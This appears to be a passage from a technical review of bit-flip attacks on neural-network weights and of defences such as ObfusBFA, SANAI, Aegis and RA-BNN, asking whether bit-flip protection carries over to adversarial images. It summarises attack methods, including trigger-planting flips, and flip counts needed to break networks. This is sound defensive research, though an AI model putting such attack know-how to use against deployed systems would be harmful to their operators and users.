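Suppose a first-layer unit receives 100 pixels, with a weight of 0.06 on each and no constant. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift its sum by at most 100 × 0.06 × 8/255 ≈ 0.19. The largest weight in the layer, 0.635, belongs to a different unit. All the weights leading out of that unit are zero, so it never affects the network's output, even if its 0.635 weight rises to 2.54.

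| Illustration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight in the layer | 0.635 | 2.54 |
| Quantisation step (largest weight / 127) | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Error from flipping a top bit (128 steps) | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Largest shift an input attacker can cause | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Top-bit flips needed to silence the unit on a mid-grey image | 10 | 3 |

The last row assumes that every pixel is 0.5, which makes the sum 3. Each flip lowers the sum by half of the top-bit error, and ReLU outputs zero once the sum reaches zero or below. An attacker who changes the input can lower the sum only to 2.81 in either column. The network computes the same function in both columns, but the unit has become about three times easier to force to zero by flipping bits.

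I chose a weight of 0.06 because it is a whole number of steps in both columns (12 and 3).

In a real layer, most weights would fall between the coarser steps, and rounding them would change the function slightly. The outlier is realistic, though. Hector and colleagues found one in the VGG-11 that failed after 10 flips. Giving each unit its own quantisation step would confine the problem to the idle unit. The scale of the weights comes up again in the experiments on adversarially trained networks with faulty weights.

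### Which defences need a test

The useful distinction is therefore between defences that preserve the network's function and those that change it, because only the latter need testing on adversarial inputs. This differs slightly from the usual division, also used in *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), between redesigning the model and checking its integrity while it runs. *ObfusBFA* classes NeuroPots, the defence with decoy neurons, as an integrity check, but reports that it lowers accuracy by 1.4%, which means it changes the network's function.

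| Defence | What it does | Function with intact weights | Test on adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, Hashtag | Compare weights with a stored checksum or hash | Same | No |
| ObfusBFA | Adds layers and neurons that do nothing | Same, apart from rounding | No |
| SANAI | Hides check bits inside the weights | Nearly the same | Yes, a brief one |
| NeuroPots | Adds decoy neurons and checks them | Changed | Yes |
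| Aegis | Leaves the network at a random early exit | Changed | Yes |
| BIN, RA-BNN | Restrict weights, or weights and activations, to two values | Changed | Yes |

Defenses that monitor the computation might also react to adversarial images, because their response can depend on the image as well as on the weights. BitShield halts the program if gradients measured at run time leave a set range, and DeepDyve verifies the main network with a separate checker network. How often adversarial images trigger these defenses has to be tested, and whether that counts as protection depends on whether the experimenter treats a halt or an alarm as a success.

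ObfusBFA relies on the attacker needing to know where in memory each damaging bit is. It moves the real weights to new addresses by inserting layers that pass every value through unchanged and neurons whose weights are all zero. The attacker's chosen flips then land on more or less random bits. On ImageNet, 10 flips cut an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.84% to 0.10%, while the protected version stayed at 75.85%. Without any attack, the defence changed the accuracy of five networks by between −0.02 and +0.01 percentage points. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 0.01 points is one image, which looks like the effect of arithmetic rounding.

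This is a practical case of two networks that compute the same function but give very different results under a bit-flip attack. The protection depends on secrecy, because Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the altered network. An attacker who could see it would be able to search it for damaging bits in the usual way. An adversarial image doesn't depend on memory addresses, so ObfusBFA has no effect on it.

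ObfusBFA cut the success rate of TBT, an attack that plants a trigger by flipping bits, from 94% on an unprotected ResNet-20 to 2% on the protected one. The trigger works only after the flips have hit the right weights, and ObfusBFA stopped the flips. This result doesn't show that the protection carries over to ordinary adversarial examples, which require no bit flips.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. It computes error-correcting check bits for the high-order bits of the most sensitive layers and uses a secret key to hide them in the low-order bits of weights elsewhere in the network. When the computer reads the weights, it uses the check bits to repair any flips. After 500 flips chosen by progressive bit search, ResNet-18 had 10.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the defence and 94.9% with it.

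Hiding the check bits alters the weights that carry them. Rahaman and colleagues report that this has no visible effect on accuracy, and that without bit errors the protected CIFAR networks match the originals to two decimal places. But as the MNIST example shows, equal clean accuracy doesn't prove that sensitivity to inputs is unchanged. Hiding one bit changes a carrier weight by at most one low-order step, which in the illustration above could raise the largest input-caused shift from 0.19 to at most 0.20. Their default setting, however, hides five bits in each carrier weight, and five low-order bits span 32 integer codes, so some weights may change much more. There is no particular reason to expect this to make the network more or less robust to adversarial images, and running AutoAttack once on both versions would settle the question.

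Rotated Robustness, a defence for language models that a later section covers, also relies on a transformation that cancels out.

### Carry-over between kinds of input change

Even a defence that does change the function may not protect against adversarial inputs. Networks trained to resist one kind of change to an image often fail against another, even though both kinds alter the same pixels. Changes to weights and changes to inputs have less in common, so protection may be even less likely to carry over from one to the other.

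Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on L∞ attacks, which change every pixel slightly, and on L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Their L1 budget was 2000/255, enough to move about eight of an image's 3,072 color values from their minimum to their maximum. They also trained networks on small rotations and shifts of the image. The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker can choose the more effective of two attack types for each image, with ε = 4/255 for L∞.

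| Training | Attacker picks L∞ or L1 | Attacker picks L∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On L∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| On the other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| On both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The network trained on L∞ had 71.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks alone, so about two-thirds of its failures in the table occur only when the attacker can also use the kind of attack it had not trained on. Robustness carried over much better in the opposite direction, with the network trained on L1 keeping 53.4% accuracy against L∞ attacks. A good result in one direction is therefore weak evidence for a good result in the other, and the same caution applies to weights and inputs.

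Training a single network on both L∞ and L1 perturbations worked best, but it did not match separate networks trained on one kind each. If there were no trade-off, the single network could have reached 66.2% accuracy against both kinds together, five points more than it did. These figures date from 2019, and newer training methods may do better.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for some data, robustness to L∞ attacks unavoidably conflicts with robustness to L1 attacks. Each example in their toy problem has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak features, each leaning very slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak features that average 0.02 in the label's direction, their sum averages 200. An L∞ attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 can shift that sum by 400, reversing its sign, but barely changes the strong feature. An L1 attacker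 with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak ones by only 2. Relying on either the strong feature or the weak ones therefore exposes a classifier to one of the attackers. They prove that no classifier for this data can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Real images are not built like this, so the theorem doesn't show the conflict is unavoidable for them. But it suggests a mechanism that could also apply to weights and inputs. A network that spreads its decision over many small contributions loses little when a few of them go badly wrong, but it may be easy to fool by changing all of them slightly.

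The network trained on both L∞ and L1 attacks, however, averaged 64.1% accuracy across the two, only three points above its accuracy when the attacker could choose between them for each image. Most images were therefore either safe from both or vulnerable to both. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly. If so, a modest overlap between resistance to bit flips and resistance to adversarial images might be partly due to easy images.

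Their MNIST results include a case where robustness only appeared to carry over. A network trained only on L∞ attacks also had high accuracy against gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks broke it. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about ε. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attack could not raise them above this threshold. L1 and L2 attacks could, but the gradient was zero below the threshold, so PGD had no gradient to follow. Training on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together produced the same gradient masking, and the resulting network had about 50% accuracy once gradient-free attacks were included.

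Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran a broader comparison on larger images, testing 32 attacks of five types against ResNet-50 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One type, elastic deformation, warps the image instead of changing its colours. Training against strong warping generally improved accuracy against strong warping and lowered it against every other type of attack. Compared with training on L∞ attacks, training on L2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against every other type.

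Kang and colleagues also found that the choice of budgets can distort the result. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges of ε, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full comparison. The harm from training against warping showed up only when they tested a range of budgets. Matching budgets is harder for weights and inputs, because no obvious number of bit flips corresponds to ε = 8/255. A test of carry-over should therefore vary both budgets, from attacks that barely affect an undefended network to attacks that ruin its accuracy.

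## Aegis, a bit-flip defence tested with adversarial images

Aegis changes what a network computes, so only an experiment can show how it affects robustness to adversarial images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Aegis only against bit flips. In 2024, four students at the University of Toronto built their own versions for a course project and attacked them with FGSM adversarial images as well as bit flips. This is probably the most direct published test of whether the protection carries over, but it is small, and several gaps make its results hard to interpret.

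### Early exits, chosen at random

An ordinary classifier produces its prediction after the last layer. A multi-exit network also has classifiers attached to earlier layers, and any of them can produce the prediction. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes the usual rule, which is to stop at the first exit whose confidence (the highest of its class probabilities) passes a preset threshold. The network does less computation on average because only harder images have to go through more layers.

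Wang and colleagues use the same structure for protection. Two of the targeted attacks from earlier in this report, TBT and TA-LBF, flip bits only in the final layer, so an image that leaves before that layer never meets the damage. The defence works like this:

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Attach a small internal classifier, with one convolutional and one fully connected layer, to each hidden layer. Train only these classifiers.
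3. For each new image, draw q exits at random from the internal classifiers and the final one.
4. Try the q exits in order of depth, and answer at the first whose confidence exceeds a threshold τ. If none does, answer at the deepest of them.

Wang and colleagues set q between 3 and 5 and τ between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the network and the data.

The random draw is meant to counter attackers who know about the exits. Without it, more than 75% of CIFAR-100 images left a VGG16 at only three exits, and an attacker could target those. With 15 exits and q = 3, each exit is a candidate for only one image in five.

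The candidate exits are drawn at random, but not every exit is equally likely to produce the output. If the images are easy enough for every exit to be confident, the shallowest of the three candidates is always used, so the first exit handles 20% of the images, the first five together handle 74%, and the thirteenth handles 0.2%. Harder images shift the balance towards the deeper exits, because the shallow ones are often not confident enough. Wang and colleagues chose q and τ so that images left about evenly across the exits, and they warn that a bad choice, such as q = 8 and τ = 0.7, would send most images out through the shallow ones.

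### Robustness training on a damaged copy

A flipped bit in an early layer distorts the signal that reaches every later exit, and random exits can't fully prevent that. Aegis therefore also uses robustness training (ROB) to prepare the internal classifiers for damage. The defender copies the network, computes the gradient of the final classifier's loss with respect to every stored bit, and flips the bits with the largest gradients. The defender then repeats the last two steps on the damaged copy, up to a set number of rounds.

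Each training image now passes through both the intact network and the damaged copy. The internal classifier at layer i receives that layer's output from both networks and learns to give the correct label for either. The original network's weights don't change.

ROB is the more likely of the two parts to help against adversarial images too, because it trains a classifier to tolerate errors in the signal it receives. But the damaged copy has the same bit flips for every image, so a classifier could learn to handle their typical effects and still fail on errors chosen to fool it.

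### What Aegis does against bit flips

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet32 and VGG16 on four datasets. The table gives attack success rates for a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may flip 50 bits. "Informed" attackers include all the exits in their search.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed exits | Aegis | Fixed exits, informed attacker | Aegis, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 70.7% | 16.3% | 19.9% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
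| TA-LBF | 100.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| ProFlip | 96.9% | 47.3% | 19.8% | 74.2% | 38.4% |

Fixed exits are enough against an attacker who targets only the final layer and doesn't know about them. They fail almost completely against an informed version of TA-LBF, but random exits still help. ProFlip can flip bits in any layer, and most of the protection against it comes from the exits. Fixed exits cut its success from 96.9% to 47.3%, random exits cut it to 24.1%, and adding ROB cut it to 19.8%. Across all eight combinations of network and dataset, ROB lowered ProFlip's success by 2 to 13 percentage points, or by 4 to 18 points when the attacker was informed.

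Wang and colleagues summarise their results as a five- to tenfold cut in attack success. The cut was at least fivefold in most of the TBT and TA-LBF tests, but it was 2.3- to 5.7-fold against ProFlip and 1.9- to 3.5-fold against informed ProFlip. The defence lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.0 points and roughly halved the average time per image on two small devices. But it enlarged the network file, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes for ResNet32 on CIFAR-10.

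The Aegis paper also reports results for progressive bit search, an untargeted attack that Aegis wasn't designed to stop. With Aegis, the number of flips needed to reduce the network to guessing rose from 20 to 96 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet32, and from 7 to 269 for the CIFAR-100 one. Some gains were much smaller, such as 39 to 79 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. Hector and colleagues' repeated training runs suggest that a doubling could be due to chance.

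*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) classes Aegis as only a partial defence because an attacker can still succeed by flipping more bits. It also says that the compilers that turn networks into stand-alone programs do not support Aegis's random exits. The paper presents an attack that flips bits in the compiled program itself and needs 1.4 flips on average. Aegis does not protect against this attack because the weights stay intact.

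### The Toronto study

Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, trained four ordinary networks: a ResNet32 and a VGG16 on MNIST digits, and the same two designs on CIFAR-10 photographs. They froze each network and made three versions of it, one with plain exits, one with exits trained with ROB, and one with exits trained on augmented data, meaning digits randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled, blurred or partly erased. The augmented version was their own idea. They suspected that ROB works much like data augmentation, by filling gaps in what the classifier has seen.

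The exits were always trained on MNIST digits, even when the frozen layers had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. All twelve defended networks therefore classify digits, while two of the four undefended ones classify photographs.

The table shows how many images each network still labelled correctly under FGSM with ε = 0.10.

| Network and data for the frozen layers | No exits | Plain exits | Exits with ROB | Exits with augmentation |
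|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, MNIST | 94.7% | 59.0% | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| VGG16, MNIST | 93.3% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 87.4% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 16.7% (on photographs) | 49.3% | 24.6% | 82.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 14.6% (on photographs) | 19.9% | 12.3% | 51.1% |

The two figures for photographs can't serve as a baseline. An ε of 0.10 is about three times the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 but only a third of the usual one for MNIST, so the photograph classifiers faced a much harder test than the digit classifiers.

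Saragih and colleagues conclude that ROB protects networks against bit flips but makes them less robust to attacks such as FGSM. They also suggest that training the exits removed much of the original networks' robustness.

In the MNIST rows, where all four versions do the same task, plain exits lowered accuracy by 36 points for ResNet32 and 23 for VGG16. Adding ROB recovered 27 and 6 of those points, so the loss came from the exits rather than from ROB. Complete Aegis, which has both parts, was still 9 and 17 points less accurate than the undefended networks.

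Training the exits cannot have erased anything from the original networks either, because their weights were frozen. An image that reached the final classifier would be classified as before. If the drop is real, it must come from the internal classifiers used at the earlier exits. These are small, and the shallow ones come after only a few layers of processing. Having several exits may also help an attacker, because a confident mistake at one early exit determines the output even if the later exits would have been right.

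### When ROB helped and when it hurt

The CIFAR-based rows do fit Saragih and colleagues' reading. ROB lowered FGSM accuracy there by 25 points for ResNet32 and 8 for VGG16. This table gives the difference between exits with ROB and plain exits, in percentage points, at each budget they tried:

| Network and data for the frozen layers | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
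| ResNet32, MNIST | +2.9 | +27.0 | +19.4 | −0.2 |
| VGG16, MNIST | −0.1 | +6.4 | +15.3 | +5.4 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | −28.2 | −24.7 | −4.3 | −1.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | −27.0 | −7.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Averaged over the four rows, the effect at ε = 0.10 is only +0.3 points. Most of the differences near zero occur where both versions have accuracy close to 100% or close to the 10% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of ROB's effect.

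Saragih and colleagues attribute the split to MNIST being an easier dataset than CIFAR-10. But every exit in this comparison was trained and tested on MNIST digits, and only the frozen layers differ.

Another possible explanation is the way ROB picks which bits to flip. It ranks them by the loss of the final classifier, which in the CIFAR-based networks was trained to recognise animals and vehicles. If Saragih and colleagues computed that loss on digits, the correct answer for a handwritten 3 would have been class 3 of CIFAR-10, which is "cat". The flipped bits would then have had little to do with recognising digits, and ROB would have trained the exits on arbitrary damage. It is unclear from the study which images they used for this step, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the MNIST rows are the fairer test of ROB.

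Saragih and colleagues also tested the networks on digits with ordinary distortions such as noise, blur and slight rotation. ROB raised accuracy on these from 65.4% to 78.1% for the MNIST-based ResNet32, and lowered it by 5 to 10 points in the other three groups. In three of the four groups, accuracy moved in the same direction as it did under FGSM at ε = 0.10. This looks more like a general change in how well the exits read disturbed digits than a trade between two kinds of security.

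The augmented version had the best FGSM accuracy of the three defended versions in every group at ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.20, the augmented MNIST-based ResNet32 had 73.1% accuracy, against 36.9% for the undefended network and about 10% for the other two defended versions. It is unclear how much the exits contributed to this, because there was no network with augmentation but without exits. The augmented versions may also have had more training, because Saragih and colleagues say, when discussing the results, that they built them on top of the plain-exit versions.

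### The bit-flip results from the same networks

Saragih and colleagues can claim a trade-off only if they also show that ROB protected these networks against bit flips. They attacked the networks with ProFlip, which plants a trigger in the network, and allowed 50 flips. They used only the version that ignores the exits.

| Network and data for the frozen layers | Plain exits | Exits with ROB | Exits with augmentation |
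|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, MNIST | 34.9% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| VGG16, MNIST | 11.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 15.2% | 14.4% | 10.6% |

Ten of the twelve success rates lie between 10.6% and 15.2%. MNIST has ten classes of roughly equal size, so about 10% of the test images belong to whichever class the attacker chooses. If Saragih and colleagues counted those images, a trigger with no effect would have a success rate of about 10%. In that case, the attack barely worked on most of these networks, and a difference such as 14.5% against 11.6% is almost no evidence about their defences.

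They report no ProFlip results for the undefended networks on MNIST, so we can't tell whether the exits stopped the attack or it was weak to begin with. The attack succeeded against Wang and colleagues' undefended networks in 88% to 97% of cases, but those tests used CIFAR-10.

ProFlip clearly had some success in only one group, the MNIST-based ResNet32. There, ROB reduced the attack's success from 34.9% to 22.4% and raised accuracy under FGSM from 59.0% to 86.0%. Taken alone, this is evidence that protection against bit flips carries over to adversarial inputs, and evidence against a trade-off between the two.

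The comparison depends heavily on one network, the plain-exit ResNet32, which did badly on every test except clean digits. Saragih and colleagues treat its accuracy on distorted digits as an outlier. If that network came out of training worse than usual, any other version would look good next to it. They report no repeated training runs, so we can't check whether this happened.

### Weaknesses of the FGSM test

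FGSM needs the gradient of a single loss, but a network with many exits has a loss for each exit. Saragih and colleagues don't say whether they took the gradient from the exit that produced the prediction, the final layer or some combination. If they attacked one exit and the prediction came from another, they ran a transfer attack between exits, and the defended networks are weaker than their scores suggest. The README for the published code, by paridhi26 in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks against Bit Flipping Attacks*, covers training, ordinary evaluation and ProFlip, but not FGSM.

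Gradient masking could explain why the defended networks did worse than the undefended ones on MNIST, if the undefended networks were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. The defended networks' small internal classifiers may be less confident and so easier to attack in one step. Attacking the wrong exit can't explain the result, because it would make the defended networks look more robust than they are. Running PGD with a logit-based loss would show whether gradient masking happened, but the study's only attack on the images was FGSM.

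Saragih and colleagues also don't state the pixel scale. If they applied ε after dividing the pixel values by the standard deviation (about 0.31 for MNIST), ε = 0.10 was a change of about 0.03 on the original 0-to-1 scale. The comparisons within a row would still hold, but nobody could compare the figures with results from other studies.

The clean accuracies raise a further doubt. At ε = 0 the attack changes nothing, so each network should score the same as it does on clean images. The undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet32 scores 84.6% in the clean-accuracy table but 73.8% in the FGSM table. The CIFAR-based VGG16 with ROB scores 90.2% in the first table and 97.5% in the second. The two evaluations must have differed in something other than the random choice of exits, perhaps the exit rule, the preprocessing or the saved copy of the network. With 10,000 test images, chance would move an accuracy near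 90% by only about 0.3 points, and the undefended network has no random exits.

None of this is unusual for coursework, and Saragih and colleagues call for testing a wider range of attacks. Their data show that someone who adds Aegis to a network can't assume the network will behave the same on adversarial images. But the data are too weak to establish whether bit-flip protection reduces or improves robustness to adversarial inputs.

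### Do multi-exit networks resist adversarial images?

Wang and colleagues mention earlier proposals to use multi-exit networks against adversarial images. In one of these, *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) claim better accuracy and robustness with less computation. If exits did provide robustness, Aegis should have some of it, and the drop in the Toronto study would be surprising.

Hu and colleagues attached exits to three networks and worked out how to attack them properly. Write Lᵢ for the loss at exit i of N. They used three main ways to make an adversarial image x′ within the budget:

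- **Single attack:** maximise Lᵢ(x′, y) for one chosen exit.
- **Average attack:** maximise (L₁ + … + L_N) / N.
- **Max-average attack:** make a single attack for every exit, then keep the image with the highest average loss.

They then report the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks produced. Accuracy can depend heavily on which exit is attacked. They adversarially trained one ResNet-38 on attacks against its final exit only, and it kept 42.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they attacked that exit but 5.6% when they attacked the second. The detail missing from the Toronto study is therefore a serious omission.

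The table compares networks with and without exits under PGD, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For networks with several exits, it gives the lowest figure across the attacks.

| Network | Several exits, ordinary training | One exit, adversarial training | Several exits, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 1.32% | 96.31% | 96.43% |
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 42.29% | 43.32% |
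| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 46.92% | 46.99% |

Nearly all the robustness comes from adversarial training. Adding exits to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under attack by at most about one percentage point, and under FGSM the ResNet-38 scored slightly lower with exits (51.05%) than without (51.11%). The best versions used 27% to 34% less computation. The "triple win" is therefore mostly a saving in computation with no loss of robustness, and these results give no reason to expect exits alone to make a network robust.

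The ordinary ResNet-38 with exits is the closest match to Aegis without ROB, but its exits follow a fixed rule, and Hu and colleagues trained the whole network together with them. Single attacks on any of its seven exits left the network with at most 0.13% accuracy. Images could still leave through the other six exits, so an image made to fool one exit evidently fooled the others too.

*NEO-KD* (2023) attributes this to the exits sharing their early layers, so a disturbance there reaches all of them. This limits how well choosing an exit at random can protect against adversarial images, because it helps only if some exits would have labelled the image correctly. That is often true after bit flips, since damage in a late layer leaves the earlier exits untouched, but an altered image enters at the first layer, ahead of every exit.

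*NEO-KD* tries to make the exits fail on different images. During adversarial training, each exit learns to match the answers that it and its neighbours give on the clean image. Each exit also learns to spread its remaining probability over its own set of wrong classes, so that the exits are less likely to make the same mistake. On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy over three exits from 45.9% to 48.3% under the max-average attack, and from 40.0% to 44.2% under the average attack. These modest gains come on top of adversarial training, which Aegis doesn't use.

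Adversarial images can also target the efficiency of these networks. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022), a paper on privacy, lists DeepSloth, an attack that removes the computing savings of early exits. An attacker who can lower the early exits' confidence can influence which exit produces the output, and in a network with fixed exits could in principle steer an image towards a layer with flipped bits. Aegis makes this harder because the final exit is often not among the candidates.

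### What a stronger test would probably find

Randomness and multiple classifiers have misled testers before. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a defence that combines the two and found severe gradient masking. Adaptive attacks cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at ε = 8/255, and on CIFAR-100 from 48% to 14%. (Testers make mistakes in both directions: an earlier version of their own report had a bug that made the changes to the images ten times too large.)

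A suitable attack on Aegis would run PGD on the average loss over all the exits, so that the network's random choice of exits wouldn't matter. Given Hu and colleagues' 0.01%, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with plain exits would very likely fall to near zero at 8/255, as would that of the undefended network. ROB is harder to predict, since nobody seems to have measured it under anything stronger than FGSM. It is unlikely to do much better, because its exits aren't trained on adversarial images. But even a gain of a few points, if it held up across several training runs, would be better evidence that bit-flip protection carries over to adversarial inputs than any figure in the Toronto study.

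No such test of Aegis appears to have followed. The claims that Wang and colleagues submitted with their code for checking cover the bit-flip attacks TBT, TA-LBF and ProFlip, and later work on the defence has considered only bit flips. Yan and colleagues, for instance, count Aegis among the defences that protect a model's parameters from flips but not its program code.

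## Networks with binary weights

A binary network stores each weight as a single bit that means +1 or −1, and usually multiplies all the weights in a layer by one shared scale. Engineers developed binary networks to save memory and computing time. These networks also resist bit flips, because a flip can only reverse a weight's sign. Their resistance to adversarial images is much less clear.

### What one flip can do

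The unit in the earlier illustration receives 100 pixels with a weight of 0.06 on each, in a layer whose largest weight is 0.635. With 8-bit storage, flipping a weight's top bit changes it by 0.64, and ten such flips silence the unit on a mid-grey image. If the layer stores only the signs of its weights, with a scale of 0.06, a flip turns 0.06 into −0.06, a change of 0.12, and the attacker needs 50 flips to silence the unit. In both cases, an attacker who changes the pixels by up to 8/255 can shift the unit's sum by 0.19.

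The damage from a flip depends on the largest weight in an 8-bit layer, but on the shared scale in a binary one. Designers often set the scale to the average size of the layer's full-precision weights. The sizes of all its weights then add up to the same total as before. That total also limits how far an input attacker can shift the sums, so, averaged over the layer's units, binarising leaves the limit where it was. (Retraining can still change it, so this is a reason to doubt carry-over and not a proof against it.)

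A single bit flip can severely damage a network with 8-bit weights, as shown in the attack logs that elliothe published in *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*. In a ResNet-18, one flip changed the code of a nearly zero weight from −1 to 127, the largest possible code. In MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, one flip changed a weight's code from −41 to 87 and cut ImageNet accuracy from 71.1% to about 0.2%.

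Lower precision alone doesn't solve this. With b bits per weight, flipping the top bit changes the weight by

largest weight × 2^(b−1) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

which is 1.01 times the largest weight at 8 bits and 1.14 times at 4 bits. Rakin and colleagues measured how many flips their targeted attack T-BFA needed to send every CIFAR-10 image to one class in a ResNet-20. It needed 6.0 flips at 8 bits, 6.2 at 6 bits, 4.4 at 4 bits and 37.6 at 2 bits. The formula gives a factor of 2 at 2 bits, so it can't explain the jump. A likelier reason is that 2-bit weights have only the codes −2, −1, 0 and 1, which leaves no room for an outlier many times larger than the other weights.

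### Binarisation-aware training and piecewise clustering

Replacing a finished network's weights by their signs would usually ruin it, so engineers binarise during training:

1. Keep a full-precision copy of every weight.
2. Run the training images through the network using only the sign of each copy, times the scale.
3. Compute the gradient for the binary weights and use it to update the full-precision copies, as if the sign function weren't there. (Its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, so training would otherwise stand still.)
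4. Repeat. When a copy crosses zero, its binary weight changes sign.
5. At the end, throw the copies away and store the signs.

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, proposed this as a defence against bit flips, along with a milder version called piecewise clustering. Clustering keeps 8-bit weights but adds a penalty to the training loss:

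loss + λ · (spread of the positive weights around their mean + spread of the negative weights around theirs)

with the penalty summed over the layers. The penalty pulls each layer's weights into two clumps and, as *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) puts it, has the effect of eliminating weights close to zero. Those are the weights that a top-bit flip can turn into the largest in the layer. Clustering also brings the largest weight nearer to the typical one, so each flip should do less harm. In the published code λ is 0.001.

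According to He and colleagues, an attacker needed 19.3 times as many bit flips to push a defended ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as to do the same to an undefended one. For VGG-11, they report a ratio of 480.1.

Later measurements by an overlapping group of researchers are much lower. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RA-BNN*, compared several defences on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Flips needed to reach about 10% |
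|---|---|---|
| None (8-bit weights) | 91.71% | 20 |
| Piecewise clustering | 90.02% | 42 |
| Sixteen times the capacity | 93.7% | 49 |
| Weight reconstruction | 88.79% | 79 |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 |
| RA-BNN | 90.18% | 1,150 |

Binary weights raised the number of bit flips the network withstood 4.5-fold here. In the same paper, they raised it from 17 to 157 on ResNet-18, but only from 34 to 48 on a small VGG network. The reported gain therefore ranges from 1.4-fold upwards, depending on the network and the baseline, and the figure of 480 should not be treated as typical. Hector and colleagues found that undefended VGG-11 networks vary a great deal in how many flips they withstand, so a different random seed could produce a difference as large as the doubling from clustering.

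### RA-BNN: binary activations and wider layers

RA-BNN (robust and accurate binary neural network) makes the activations binary as well as the weights, so a unit passes on +1 if its sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs to the first layer (the image itself) and the last layer are not binary. On ResNet-20, compared with binary weights alone, binary activations raised the number of flips from 89 to 1,080 but lowered clean accuracy from 89.01% to 82.33%.

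To recover the accuracy, Rakin and colleagues widen the network by adding channels, the groups of units in a layer that share one filter. Doubling or tripling every layer would multiply the network's size by four or nine, so they let training decide where to add them:

1. Start with a binary network of ordinary width, and give each channel a trainable score.
2. Turn the score into a probability, add random noise, and round the result to 0 (channel off) or 1 (channel on).
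3. Train the scores along with the weights, using the gradient of the unrounded value. A channel joins the network when it first switches on.
4. After the width has settled, remove the channels that are off and retrain the weights of the rest.

On ResNet-20, the extra channels brought clean accuracy back to 90.18% but raised the flip count only from 1,080 to 1,150, so nearly all the protection came from the binary activations. The channels mattered more on the small VGG, where the binary version without them fell to chance after 1,969 flips, while RA-BNN still had 80.39% accuracy when the test stopped at 5,000.

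| Network and data | Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 8-bit | 69.1% | 0.1% | 13 |
| | Binary weights and activations | 51.9% | 4.3% | 5,000 |
| | RA-BNN | 60.9% | 37.1% | 5,000 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 8-bit | 75.2% | 1.0% | 23 |
| | Binary weights and activations | 66.1% | 15.5% | 5,000 |
| | RA-BNN | 72.3% | 54.2% | 5,000 |

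In 2021 the group reported that RA-BNN's gain on CIFAR-10 was more than 125-fold. In the 2025 version they reported a gain of up to 100-fold, and the figures in the first table give 58-fold for ResNet-20. Even the 58-fold gain is far larger than the variation between random seeds.

On ImageNet, bit flips lowered RA-BNN's accuracy by 24 points, on top of the 8 points lost to binarising, so the claim that it can "completely defeat" bit-flip attacks is too strong. When the attacker tried to make the ResNet-18 version assign every CIFAR-10 image to one class, its accuracy fell to chance after 4,230 flips. The 5,000-flip limit is based on an estimate that an attacker who needs 95 hours for 91 flips would need about seven months for 5,000. The GPU attacks of 2026 produce far more flips, although the attacker can't freely choose which bits flip.

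There is also a question about the attack. Binary activations have no useful derivative, so RA-BNN trains with a smooth substitute for the sign function:

f(z) = k · (√2·t·z − sign(z)·t²z²/2) if |z| < √2/t, and k · sign(z) otherwise

Here k is the larger of 1/t and 1, and t grows from 0.01 to 10 during training. As t grows, the substitute changes from an almost straight line to something close to a step. Its slope is nonzero for z between −141 and 141 at the start of training, and between −0.14 and 0.14 at the end.

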